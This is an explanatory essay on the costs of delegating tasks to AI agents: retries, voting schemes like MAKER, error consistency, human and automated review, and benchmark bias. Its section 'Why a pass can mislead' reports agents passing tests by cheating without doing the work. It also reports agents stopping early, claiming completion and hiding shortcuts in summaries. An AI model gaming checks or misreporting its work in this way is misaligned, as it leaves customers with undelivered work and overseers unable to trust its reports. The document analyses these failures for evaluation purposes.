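It is pessimistic to assume that the firm pays in full for every failed attempt, because some agents visibly crash early. If the firm could stop each attempt as soon as it failed, the eight-hour task would cost about $430 under a constant hazard and $160 under the Weibull. Splitting the task also lowers the cost, if the parts are separable and the firm can tell whether each one worked. Four two-hour parts cost $40 each, or $160 in total, under either curve.

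The Weibull figures are too optimistic if k is low only because tasks differ in difficulty. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the agent completes 25% of eight-hour tasks on average, which works out to about $320 per success. That figure is right for a firm that tries each task once and gives up on the failures. A firm that needs every task done would pay $160 for each easy task and about $20,000 for each hard one. Such a firm should therefore hand a task to a person after a few failures.

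### Ord's estimate of hourly costs

The $10 rate is only an illustration, and real rates are hard to find. METR wants to know the best an agent can do, so it lets each keep working until extra spending stops helping. The total bill can be many times the amount needed to get the result.

To get around this, Ord used a chart from METR's page on GPT-5 that showed how each model's time horizon grew with spending. He divided cost by horizon to get an hourly rate and looked for two points on each curve. The "sweet spot" is where the hourly rate is lowest. The saturation point is where a 10% increase in spending extends the horizon by only 1%.

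The $0.40 to $40 range he found applies only at the models' sweet spots. Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour at its sweet spot but $13 by the time its curve levelled off. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its limit of about 1.5 hours, or $525 per attempt. Half of those attempts fail, so each success would cost $1,050, compared with $180 for an engineer paid $120 an hour.

Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly rates. Ord took this as moderate evidence that part of the growth in horizons came from rising spending, and that practical use would increasingly lag behind METR's headline trend.

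The evidence is thin, as he acknowledges. The chart covered few models, and METR seems to have estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer ones from those of the older o1. Some curves also jumped at the end because a model did not submit its answer until the last moment, so it was hard to see where they levelled off.

The method may also overstate what a typical task costs. A higher spending limit extends the horizon partly by letting the agent finish longer and more expensive tasks. Suppose an agent needs a limit of $20 per task to reach a two-hour horizon but completes most two-hour tasks for $2. Dividing the limit by the horizon gives $10 an hour, but those tasks cost $1 an hour.

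### How fast are prices falling?

Ord asked what the best performance costs when it first appears, but the same performance usually gets cheaper afterwards. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year for leading models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* uses this kind of decline to argue that the costs Ord worries about may not last.

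Epoch AI's own estimates show price declines that are at least as steep. Its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token (the small unit of text by which developers charge) fell more than tenfold at equal performance between April 2023 and March 2025, though the decline varied widely between tasks. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the lowest price of reaching a given level of performance was falling 13-fold every year, taking into account both the choice of model and how long it reasons.

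*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower decline. It combines about 21,000 prices with benchmark scores to build a market-wide index of the list price per token for a given level of capability. The index leaves out discounts, so it doesn't measure what buyers paid. From January 2025 to July 2026, it fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from roughly 10% to 59%. Existing models hardly got cheaper, and nearly all of the decline came from new models that were more capable but cost about as much as the ones they surpassed. The index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

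A newer model may use more tokens on the same task, so the price per token doesn't show what finished work costs. Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task but could not tell from the data whether it had risen or fallen. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to all the earlier months. Zhu has since withdrawn a per-task result reported in an August version of the paper. Zhu's task prices cover only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch's estimate, so they don't refute it.

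The relevant estimate depends on the buyer. A firm that keeps doing the same kind of task can switch to the cheapest model that does it, so the estimates from Gundlach and colleagues and from Epoch fit it better. But a firm that always buys the newest model for its longest tasks may see no decline, since each new model launches at about the old price. If o3's $350 an hour fell at the rates Gundlach and colleagues found, the same performance would cost $35 to $70 a year later, well below the engineer's $120. At Zhu's 40% decline, it would still cost $210.

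### A lower price or a longer horizon?

Cheaper agents make retries more affordable, while more reliable ones need fewer of them. To compare the two, let R be the person's hourly cost divided by the agent's. The agent is cheaper as long as it needs fewer than R attempts on average, so the longest task worth giving it is

t* = h × (log₂ R)^(1/k).

At $120 and $10 an hour, R is 12. The table starts from the agent with a two-hour horizon and changes one thing at a time:

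| Change | Longest task, constant hazard | Longest task, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 hours | 17 hours |
| Price falls by 40% | 8.6 hours | 23 hours |
| Price falls to a thirteenth | 15 hours | 55 hours |
| Horizon doubles | 14 hours | 34 hours |

Under a constant hazard, doubling the horizon has the same effect as cutting the price to a twelfth. With a k of 0.6, retries on long tasks succeed more often, so a price cut helps more, and cutting the price to a little over a quarter is enough to match doubling the horizon.

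A developer choosing between a cheaper model and a more reliable one should consider which curve its customers' work follows. If horizons double every seven months, they grow about 3.3-fold in a year, and so does the longest task worth delegating. A thirteenfold price cut only doubles that length under a constant hazard, but more than triples it with a k of 0.6, which is about as much as a year's growth in horizons.

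## Which errors repetition and voting can remove

A firm that retries a whole task pays for all of it again, including the parts that were right the first time. Repeating each small step instead, and settling on an answer before moving on, makes long tasks far cheaper to get right, as long as errors are independent between attempts. No amount of repetition removes correlated errors, which several attempts share.

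### How MAKER works

Cognizant's AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin built MAKER, a system for running language models through very long tasks, and described how it works in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025).

MAKER starts by splitting a task into the smallest possible steps. A separate call to a language model handles each step and receives only the information that step requires. A single agent doing the whole task would have to work from a growing record of its earlier steps, and language models become less reliable as that record gets longer.

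MAKER has several calls attempt the same step and counts each answer as a vote. It keeps collecting votes until one answer leads every other by k. If k is 3, the step is settled when the first three answers match. If one of the three differs, the leading answer needs at least two more votes.

MAKER also discards any answer that is too long or in the wrong format and asks for a new one. Both are signs that the model has become confused. In one attempt at a puzzle, the model overlooked that one disk lay beneath another, found three legal moves instead of one, and kept contradicting itself until it ran out of space. MAKER doesn't try to repair a badly formatted answer, because the reasoning behind it is more likely to be wrong too.

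### A million moves without a mistake

The researchers tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. The player can move only one disk at a time and can't put a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) notes that leading reasoning models working alone had failed beyond about eight disks, which take 255 moves.

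Each call received the previous move, the position of the disks and a procedure for solving the puzzle. It returned the next move and the resulting position, which MAKER passed to the next step.

The researchers first measured several models' error rates and costs on a random sample of steps. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, with k = 3. Although gpt-4.1-nano had a lower price per token and o3-mini made fewer errors, gpt-4.1-mini had the lowest expected cost for the whole job among the proprietary models, by thousands of dollars. The open model gpt-oss-20B would have been cheaper, but the service that hosted it was less dependable. A more expensive reasoning model would have cost more in total than gpt-4.1-mini even if it had made no mistakes and needed only one vote per step.

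MAKER completed every move correctly. It used at least three votes per step, which required more than 3.1 million calls. Very few steps needed many extra votes, so the first three votes at each step accounted for almost all the cost.

One perfect run is weak evidence of how often MAKER would succeed, since a system that finishes a third of the time could also have managed it. The vote counts are better evidence because the number of undecided steps fell exponentially after the third round, as the researchers' theory predicted.

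### Why reliability is cheap when errors are independent

Let p be the chance that a single vote is correct. Assume that votes are independent and, to be pessimistic, that all wrong votes for a step go to the same answer. The chance that the correct answer wins is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Swapping every vote in a sequence that ends with the wrong answer ahead by k produces one that ends with the correct answer ahead by k. The new sequence has k more correct votes and k fewer wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely, where p is the probability that a vote is correct. If each vote is 99% accurate, the odds in favour of the correct answer are therefore 99^k to 1, and raising k by one cuts the error rate by a factor of about 99.

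For a task with s steps, the chance of getting them all right is

P = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s).

At 99% accuracy per vote, a million-step task gives these results:

| Lead required (k) | Chance that a step goes wrong | Average votes per step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1.0 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 2.0 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 3.1 | 36% |
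| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 4.1 | 99% |

Raising k from 3 to 4 costs a third more and increases the chance of success from 36% to 99%. A k of 3 was enough for MAKER because gpt-4.1-mini was wrong only about once in 1,000 answers.

Each vote moves the correct answer's lead by 2p − 1 on average, so a step needs about k/(2p − 1) votes. If a vote costs c, the whole task costs about

c × s × k / (2p − 1).

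The k needed for a given chance of success grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so total cost grows roughly as s ln s. For a 90% chance of success in this example, a million steps need k = 4 and a billion need k = 5. The billion-step task therefore costs about 1,250 times as much as the million-step one, rather than the 1,000 times it would cost if k stayed at 4. The votes for a step can run in parallel, so a higher k needn't slow the work down much.

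The cost stays this low only when each call handles few steps. If each call handles m steps in a row, two calls agree only if they match on all m. For the same k, this multiplies the cost by 1/p^(m − 1). At 99% accuracy per step, ten steps per call add only 9% to the cost, but 100 steps per call make the task 2.7 times as expensive, and 1,000 make it about 23,000 times as expensive.

### When every vote contains the same error

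Suppose that at one step in a million, on average, every call makes the same mistake. The chance that a million-step task contains no such step is

(1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 37%.

No number of votes can raise the chance of success above this limit. If the other steps are 99% accurate, the chance is 13% with k = 3 and 36% with k = 4, and any number of further votes would add less than half a percentage point. For a 90% chance of success, the shared error would have to be almost ten times rarer.

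Voting lowers accuracy if the calls share an error most of the time but not always. If 60% of votes at a step go to the same wrong answer and the rest are correct, a single vote is right 40% of the time. With voting, the correct answer wins 23% of the time at k = 3 and less than 2% of the time at k = 10.

MAKER came close to this at step 10,241, which took 18 votes. The correct answer won by three, so at least eight of the votes must have been wrong, which would be almost impossible if each had a one in 1,000 chance of error. In the published wrong answers, the model misread which disk was at the top of a peg and made the same illegal move. Some of these answers listed the resulting position differently, so MAKER counted them as different answers, which split the wrong votes. The researchers could not find out why a few steps like this one were so much harder than the rest.

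Discarding suspicious answers helped mainly with steps where errors were correlated. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, but they were too rare to affect the average error rate much. If errors were independent, the researchers expected at most one or two steps in the whole task to start with two wrong votes. When they allowed long answers and repaired bad formatting, many more steps did. Rejecting the long and badly formatted answers prevented some of these cases.

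A firm can't easily rule out shared errors in advance. When the researchers ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 sample steps, no step went wrong both times. But a sample of that size has a 37% chance of missing a shared error that affects one step in 10,000, and such an error would occur about 100 times in the full task.

### Do agents make the same mistakes each time?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent AI errors are by asking models to do the same task many times. They divided the error into two parts:

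error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared error of 4, all of it from bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has the same squared error, but all of it comes from variance, and averaging its answers gives 10.

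Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the model that always answers 12 and 1 for the model that alternates.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, questions about AI safety, and SWE-bench, in which agents fix real software problems. They usually collected at least 30 answers per question. On SWE-bench, they recorded which tests each attempt passed, so a test that failed every time contributed to bias, while one that failed only sometimes contributed to both bias and variance.

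On every kind of task, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. To check whether harder questions were simply taking longer and producing less consistent answers, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts were still less consistent, although about as accurate on average.

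Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy general-knowledge questions, but equally or less consistent on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a procedure for minimising a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell much faster than variance.

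Researchers tested repetition by averaging o4-mini's answers to science questions. Averaging E answers cut the variance to about 1/E and left the bias unchanged. If an agent starts with a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 3, its error is 4. Averaging three answers lowers the error to 2 and averaging 30 lowers it to 1.1, but averaging more answers can't lower it below 1.

Long tasks can remain less reliable than short ones after repetition, even when variance makes up a larger share of their error. Suppose a short task has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 1, while a long one has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 16. Variance is half the error on the short task and 80% of it on the long one. Averaging 16 attempts lowers the error to about 1.1 on the short task but only to 5 on the long one.

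Hägele and colleagues warn that averaging is impractical when an agent acts in the world, because the agent usually can't return to the starting point and try again. It can draft an email ten times and send the best version, but it can't send ten emails and average the results. MAKER avoided this problem by voting on each move before making it.

### Objections to the measure

Critics objected that the study's measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A model that almost never fails can score close to 1 if its few failures are inconsistent, while a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0. A model may also count as incoherent if it deliberately varies its moves in a game, even though this can be the best strategy.

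The researchers accepted that the word had caused confusion. They said they were studying only whether errors are consistent across repeated attempts, and revised the wording to make this clearer. A firm deciding whether to buy more attempts needs to know how consistent the errors are, but also how large the total error is.

Some critics thought the result on long tasks was trivial, because harder tasks lead to more random mistakes, which raises variance's share of the error unless systematic errors increase as well. Comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question partly answers this objection, because the difficulty is the same. It doesn't show that the extra length caused the inconsistency, since inconsistent reasoning may instead make an attempt longer.

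The criticism of the claims about model size is stronger. The study's abstract emphasises that larger, more capable models are sometimes less consistent, but in most comparisons their consistency stayed the same or improved. One of the researchers replied that two of the three main settings showed a clear link between intelligence and inconsistent errors. However, one of those settings was the mathematical exercise and the other was a survey of people's opinions about AI models, animals, humans and organisations. Neither provides much evidence about whether a larger model's errors would be less consistent on a firm's own work.

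Hägele and colleagues also conclude that failures of future AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics replied that a model can fail a test because it lacks ability, not because it wants something else, and that tests on today's models are poor evidence about far more capable ones. The researchers answered that measured trends have often held as models grew, and that they trust these more than thought experiments. In the paper, they make an exception for badly chosen training goals, because a model trained towards one could become more consistently wrong as it improves.

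### From a puzzle to open-ended work

The Towers of Hanoi was unusually well suited to voting. The researchers gave every call a procedure that always leads to the solution, and each step had one correct answer that they could identify by exact comparison. The error rate per step barely changed as they added disks. They could measure this rate in advance because they already knew the correct answers.

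Software development, research and business planning rarely meet all the conditions for voting to work. Two good programmers may solve the same problem with completely different code, so exact voting would count their solutions as conflicting answers. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* suggests having a language model judge whether two answers mean the same thing. But if one model judges every vote, its mistakes become errors common to all the votes.

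Choosing the steps can be harder than carrying them out. Cognizant describes MAKER as a way to execute a known plan and leaves planning and generating ideas for later work. If the plan solves the wrong problem, careful execution won't correct it.

The researchers did try a version in which agents chose how to divide the work. The agents split multiplication problems into simpler ones and voted on the divisions, the answers and how to combine them. With enough votes, they solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers, in both cases better than a single agent. This is only modest evidence that voting can help with planning, because multiplication has one correct answer and well-known ways to break it down.

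*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) places MAKER in a broader mathematical theory of how groups of agents can stop errors from building up. It calls the connection "structural rather than mechanism-level", because MAKER relies on repeated random samples while the theory assumes dependable checks on each part of the work. Its main model excludes general debates between AI agents, whose arguments can be persuasive and confidently wrong. Agents reviewing a business plan would be closer to such a debate than to voting on a puzzle move.

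MAKER therefore supports voting for the parts of a long job that have clear instructions and comparable answers, such as extracting figures from documents or applying a fixed rule to thousands of records. It provides little evidence about jobs where the hard part is deciding what to do. Many real jobs contain both kinds of work. In the Bun rewrite, translating a function by following the porting guide was fairly close to a MAKER step, but writing the guide was not.

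### What to buy for each kind of error

A firm can learn which kind of error it faces by running its failed tasks several more times. If the agent usually succeeds, more attempts or a vote will help. If it keeps making the same mistake, the firm should spend its money on better training, clearer instructions or a different kind of checker. An agent that fails in a new way every time may lack the ability to do the task and need better training or a stronger model.

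GPT-5 always failed on about a third of METR's two-hour tasks. Even if repetition let it succeed on every task where its results were mixed, its success rate would rise only from about half to two-thirds.

Making shared errors rarer can be worth far more than adding votes. Suppose a million-step task has $100,000 at stake, each vote costs a tenth of a cent and is 99% accurate, and the firm already requires an answer to lead by k = 4 votes. Moving to k = 5 would cost about $1,020. If all errors are independent, this adds one percentage point to the chance of success and roughly pays for itself. If a shared error also occurs once in a million steps, the extra votes are worth only about $380. Making the shared error ten times rarer would raise the chance of success from 36% to 90%, which is worth about $53,000.

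Clearer instructions can achieve this cheaply because one correction applies to every step, as Sumner's rule against empty stand-ins did in the Bun rewrite. More attempts may also be the wrong remedy when an agent forgets an instruction during a long job, even if its mistakes vary. Repeating the instruction just before the relevant decision costs almost nothing, and a firm can use past failures to test whether it works.

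A different checker helps only with errors it doesn't also make. Suppose the firm in the example adds a second model and has a person settle every disagreement correctly. If the second model makes a tenth of the first one's shared errors, the chance of success rises from 36% to 90%. If it makes half of them, the chance rises only to 60%. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that the errors of more capable models are becoming more alike, and Catalini and colleagues penalise AI checkers in their model for this reason. Before paying for a second model, the firm should test it on mistakes the first one has made. A software test or a person with access to other information may catch more of them than another language model would.

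## What it costs to check the work

Before paying someone to review an agent's work, a firm can compare the price with what the review is likely to save. A check is worth buying when

price of the check < chance of failure × chance of detection × loss avoided.

A check that catches 80% of an agent's failures and saves $5,000 per catch is worth up to $400 per run if the agent fails 10% of the time, and up to $40 if it fails 1% of the time.

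Catching a failure usually saves less than the failure's full cost, because someone still has to repair the work. If the repair costs $1,000, catching a $5,000 failure saves $4,000, and the check is worth up to $320.

A second check is worth less than the first because fewer failures remain. In the first example, 2% of the work is still wrong after one check. A second check that catches 80% of those failures is worth at most $80, and less if the two checkers make the same mistakes.

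### Work that machines can check

Once someone has built a check, a computer can often repeat it for almost nothing. Bun's developers already had a test suite when the rewrite began, so Sumner only had to pay to run it. A person reading a program of 535,496 lines at, say, 500 lines an hour would take about 1,070 hours. At $120 an hour, that would cost $128,000, nearly as much as the agents' whole bill. The tests still missed some regressions because they cover only the situations their authors thought of.

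Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, allows a more complete check. An author states a theorem and writes its proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. If the kernel accepts the proof, whether a person or an AI model wrote it, the theorem holds in every case it describes. Lean also displays a warning when a proof contains a placeholder instead of an argument.

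Lean can't check whether the theorem means what its author intended. An agent could prove any claim about numbers that are both even and odd, because no such numbers exist. A person therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it uses. This takes no longer for a thousand-page proof than for a ten-page one, so human checking takes less time relative to the work as proofs get longer.

### Work that needs an expert's judgement

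A test suite can't show whether a research project has answered its question, so Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had experts judge the work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new data differ too much from the data a model was built to handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

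The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but they abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One reviewer objected that an agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after the few it tried didn't work. When the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same faults appeared.

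Grading the work probably cost more than the agents' use of the model. The agents spent roughly $1,000 to $1,250 of their $3,000. Kirgis and colleagues write that grading at this depth takes days of an expert's time, and two eight-hour days at $120 an hour would cost $1,920.

Such a review can still be worth buying. Before the experiment, twelve collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance that an agent's paper would deserve at least a weak acceptance. If the chance of failure is therefore 70% and a reviewer catches 90% of bad papers, a $1,920 review pays for itself when relying on a bad paper would cost more than about $3,000.

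Less thorough reviews are also less accurate. In two experiments that Kirgis and colleagues cite, NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail at research. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, which may have made them harsher. But they were confident in their judgements, and the scores were far from borderline.

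### What one company did when output doubled

A firm whose agents produce more work than its experts can review has to hire more reviewers, check less or let software do some of the checking. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that did some of each. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes that colleagues can review before it is merged into the program. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

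The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it. As a control, they used coworkers whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.5 at the level of use reached in April 2026, though some other methods gave smaller effects.

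The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests tripled, so the percentages understate the increase in work that no person checked. The number of pull requests without human review grew roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

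By April 2026, reviewers' time had become expensive compared with the AI tools that wrote the code. Developers used an average of $856 worth of Claude Code that month, or about $19 per pull request, while ten minutes of a reviewer's time at $120 an hour cost $20.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and AI-written changes were not unusually likely to need a bug fix within two weeks. The human reviews that disappeared may have caught few faults that tests and automated reviewers missed, in which case the company was right to stop paying for them. But He and colleagues warn that their measures miss many defects, outages and maintenance problems, which may take longer to appear.

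The study is good evidence that human review became a bottleneck. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to merging, even after allowing for their size. The study is much weaker evidence of what the company lost by bypassing human review. The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so other firms may see smaller gains in output and less pressure on their reviewers.

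### From written code to released software

Review is only one of the stages between writing code and delivering software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured several of these stages for more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, so that the comparison group was less likely to be using AI too.

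The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone. The estimated effect of adopting all three was much larger for writing code than for releasing software:

| Weekly output | Multiple of output before adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
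| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more code is a poor substitute for more human effort. If the two count equally at one stage, the stage produces

Y = (½X^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3),

where X is the incoming code, H is human effort and the exponent −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. Starting with X and H both at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. If human effort also rises by half, doubling the code raises output by 68%.

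In this model, people are the bottleneck, but they may be busy with work other than checking. The gain falls from 150% for pull requests to 30% for releases. Between those two points, people review the code, but they also decide which features to include and prepare the release. The gain in releases may also be smaller because developers put more changes into each one. The release figure is less certain than the others because it covers only the minority of developers who had published a release in the weeks before they adopted the tool.

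Faster checking may not help if nobody wants the extra software. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps rose in most of the four app marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them.

### Documents that nobody checks

Code has tests and reviewers, but a user who delegates edits to a ledger or a report may never compare the result with the original. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) simulated long editing jobs in 52 fields, including accounting, recipes and music notation. Every edit came with an instruction to undo it. For example, a model had to split a ledger into a separate file for each type of expense and then merge the files. A perfect model would restore the original, so the researchers could measure errors without preparing a correct answer for every task.

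After ten such round trips, the three best models had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the documents' content. The average for all 19 models was 50%. Python code was an exception, and 17 of the models preserved it almost perfectly.

Most of the damage came from a few serious errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model in the study, made a severe error in 6.5% of documents on the first round trip, and had made at least one in 38% by the tenth. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best models mostly kept it but introduced errors, which are probably harder for a reader to notice.

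If severe errors cost $2,000 each and a reader catches 80% of them, checking Gemini's first round trip is worth up to $104, which pays for 52 minutes of checking at $120 an hour. If each error costs $100, the check is worth up to $5.20, or less than three minutes. Checking early also lets the user return to a good version before later edits build on an error.

The simulation had no human checkers, so it didn't measure how many errors people would catch or how long checking would take them. In each round trip, the model made an edit and then tried to undo it, which gave it two chances to go wrong, but users rarely undo every edit. Giving four of the models basic tools for editing files and running code made their results slightly worse, though Laban and colleagues did not test more advanced harnesses. The share of content that OpenAI's models preserved rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in 16 months,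 so newer models may do less damage.

### Why a pass can mislead

An agent can make a check less effective by passing it without doing the work, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did in METR's tests. The measured success rate then depends on how the tester counts those runs.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It completes 50 properly, passes 20 by cheating and fails 30. Its success rate is 70% if the tester counts cheating as success, 50% if it counts as failure and 62.5% if those runs are left out. A customer should use the 50% figure, because cheating doesn't deliver the work. A researcher who wants to know what the agent is capable of could fix the bugs that allowed the cheating and run the 20 tasks again, since the agent might have been able to do them properly.

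The test in this example caught only 30 of the 50 failures. At that detection rate, the $400 check at the start of this section would be worth $300.

Agents can also mislead the people who read their reports. Users who gave Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 long, difficult jobs have described agents that stopped early, reported that they had finished and left shortcuts out of their summaries. These accounts come largely from tasks that were near the limit of the agents' abilities and had no simple automatic test, so they don't show how common the problem is in everyday use.

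An AI reviewer may also believe a misleading summary. Hiding the writer's reasoning from the reviewer, as Sumner did, makes this less likely, and so does telling the reviewer which shortcuts to look for.

Even honestly reported work has to be checked for quality. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a paper more convincing. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them and supplied code to reproduce their results, but the papers were still bad.

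### What automated reviews cost and how accurate they are

AI reviewers are much cheaper than experts. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could use three outside services that review research papers. Two were free, and a review from the third, refine.ink, was worth $60. When a failure costs $5,000, a $60 review that catches 80% of failures is worth buying if the agent fails more than 1.5% of the time. If the review catches only 20% of failures, that threshold rises to 6%.

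Measuring how many failures an AI reviewer catches is harder. The AI reviewers in this experiment raised many of the faults that the experts later found, and the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance. But since both papers were bad, a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. One of the free services recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports.

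The reviews were also less useful than they could have been, because they listed the most serious faults among many minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their methods.

Laban and colleagues wrote a separate program for each field to measure how much a document had changed. General-purpose measures, including asking GPT-5.4 to judge the difference, explained at most a quarter of the variation in those programs' scores. A reliable check may therefore need a specialised tool, which costs more to build but can pay for itself if the firm uses it often.

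For code, He and colleagues note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate automated reviewers. A firm can run its own test by giving a reviewer some good work and some work with known faults. Including good work matters because false alarms cost money. The table compares two hypothetical reviewers when 10% of the work is faulty and every warning costs $300 to investigate:

| | Strict reviewer | Selective reviewer |
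|---|---|---|
| Share of faulty work it flags | 90% | 70% |
| Share of good work it flags | 40% | 5% |
| Value per review if a missed fault costs $5,000 | $315 | $316 |
| Value per review if a missed fault costs $2,000 | $45 | $106 |

The two reviewers are worth about the same when a fault costs $5,000. When faults cost less, the selective reviewer is better value, even though it misses more of them.

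### Why average scores misdirect spending

To decide which checks to pay for, a firm needs to know how often an agent fails at the firm's own tasks, but often it has only an average score from a public benchmark. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) compares using an AI model to crossing a bridge that is solid near its supports and weak between them, without being able to see where the supports are.

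Suppose half of a bridge's spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but the long spans make up 80% of the bridge's length, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. Someone who needs spans shorter than 6 metres might wrongly trust the bridge because of its 5-metre average.

In the full model, the supports are the tasks the AI knows how to do, and they lie at random points with density λ. The average gap between them is 1/λ, but a randomly chosen task falls in a gap with an average length of 2/λ. The expected squared error is a sixth of that length, or 1/(3λ). A user who can't tell where the model is reliable should use it only if

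1/(3λ) ≤ q,

where q is the largest expected squared error at which using the model is still better than the alternative. Doubling λ halves the error, but the gaps remain just as uneven relative to one another. This is one explanation for why models with much better average scores still fail in surprising places.

A user who knows which tasks a model does badly can avoid giving it those tasks, and so benefit from a model that is too unreliable to use for everything. Once the model is good enough to use for everything, this knowledge is less useful.

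The factor of two depends on averaging over gaps instead of tasks. A benchmark that sampled tasks in the same proportions as the user's work would not have this bias. Gans gives a more general condition in a second paper, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026). An organisation's losses are higher than the benchmark suggests when the tasks it does most are the ones the system handles worst, and lower when it mostly does tasks the system handles well.

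Consider a firm whose documents contain many complex tables:

| | Share of benchmark | Share of firm's work | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with complex tables | 5% | 60% | 30% |
| Other tasks | 95% | 40% | 5% |

The agent's error rate is about 6% on the benchmark but 20% at the firm. Halving the errors on tables would lower the overall error rate by less than one percentage point on the benchmark and by nine points at the firm. Cutting the error rate on other tasks from 5% to 3% would lower it by 1.9 points on the benchmark and by only 0.8 at the firm. A developer that wants a better benchmark score would therefore work on the other tasks, even though improving the work on tables would help the firm more. Gans wants AI providers to publish results for each type of task, so that organisations can weight them to match their own work.

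### When to audit first

The same firm can buy a $500 check that catches 80% of errors, and each uncaught error costs $5,000. If the firm relies on the benchmark, it values the check at $250 per task and doesn't buy it. If it knows that its own average error rate is 20%, it values the check at $800 and checks every task, for a net gain of $300 per task. If it also knows that the errors are concentrated in tasks with tables, it checks only those tasks and gains an average of $420 per task.

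To find this out, the firm could pay experts $150 per task to grade 100 past tasks, for a total of $15,000. The audit would pay for itself after 36 tasks if the firm would otherwise buy no checks, and after 125 if it would otherwise check every task.

An audit is worth paying for only if its result could change what the firm does. In this example, whatever the audit found about the two types, it would be worth checking every task if a check cost $50 and no tasks if it cost $2,000. Even at those prices, the audit might show that the firm should not use the agent for tables at all.

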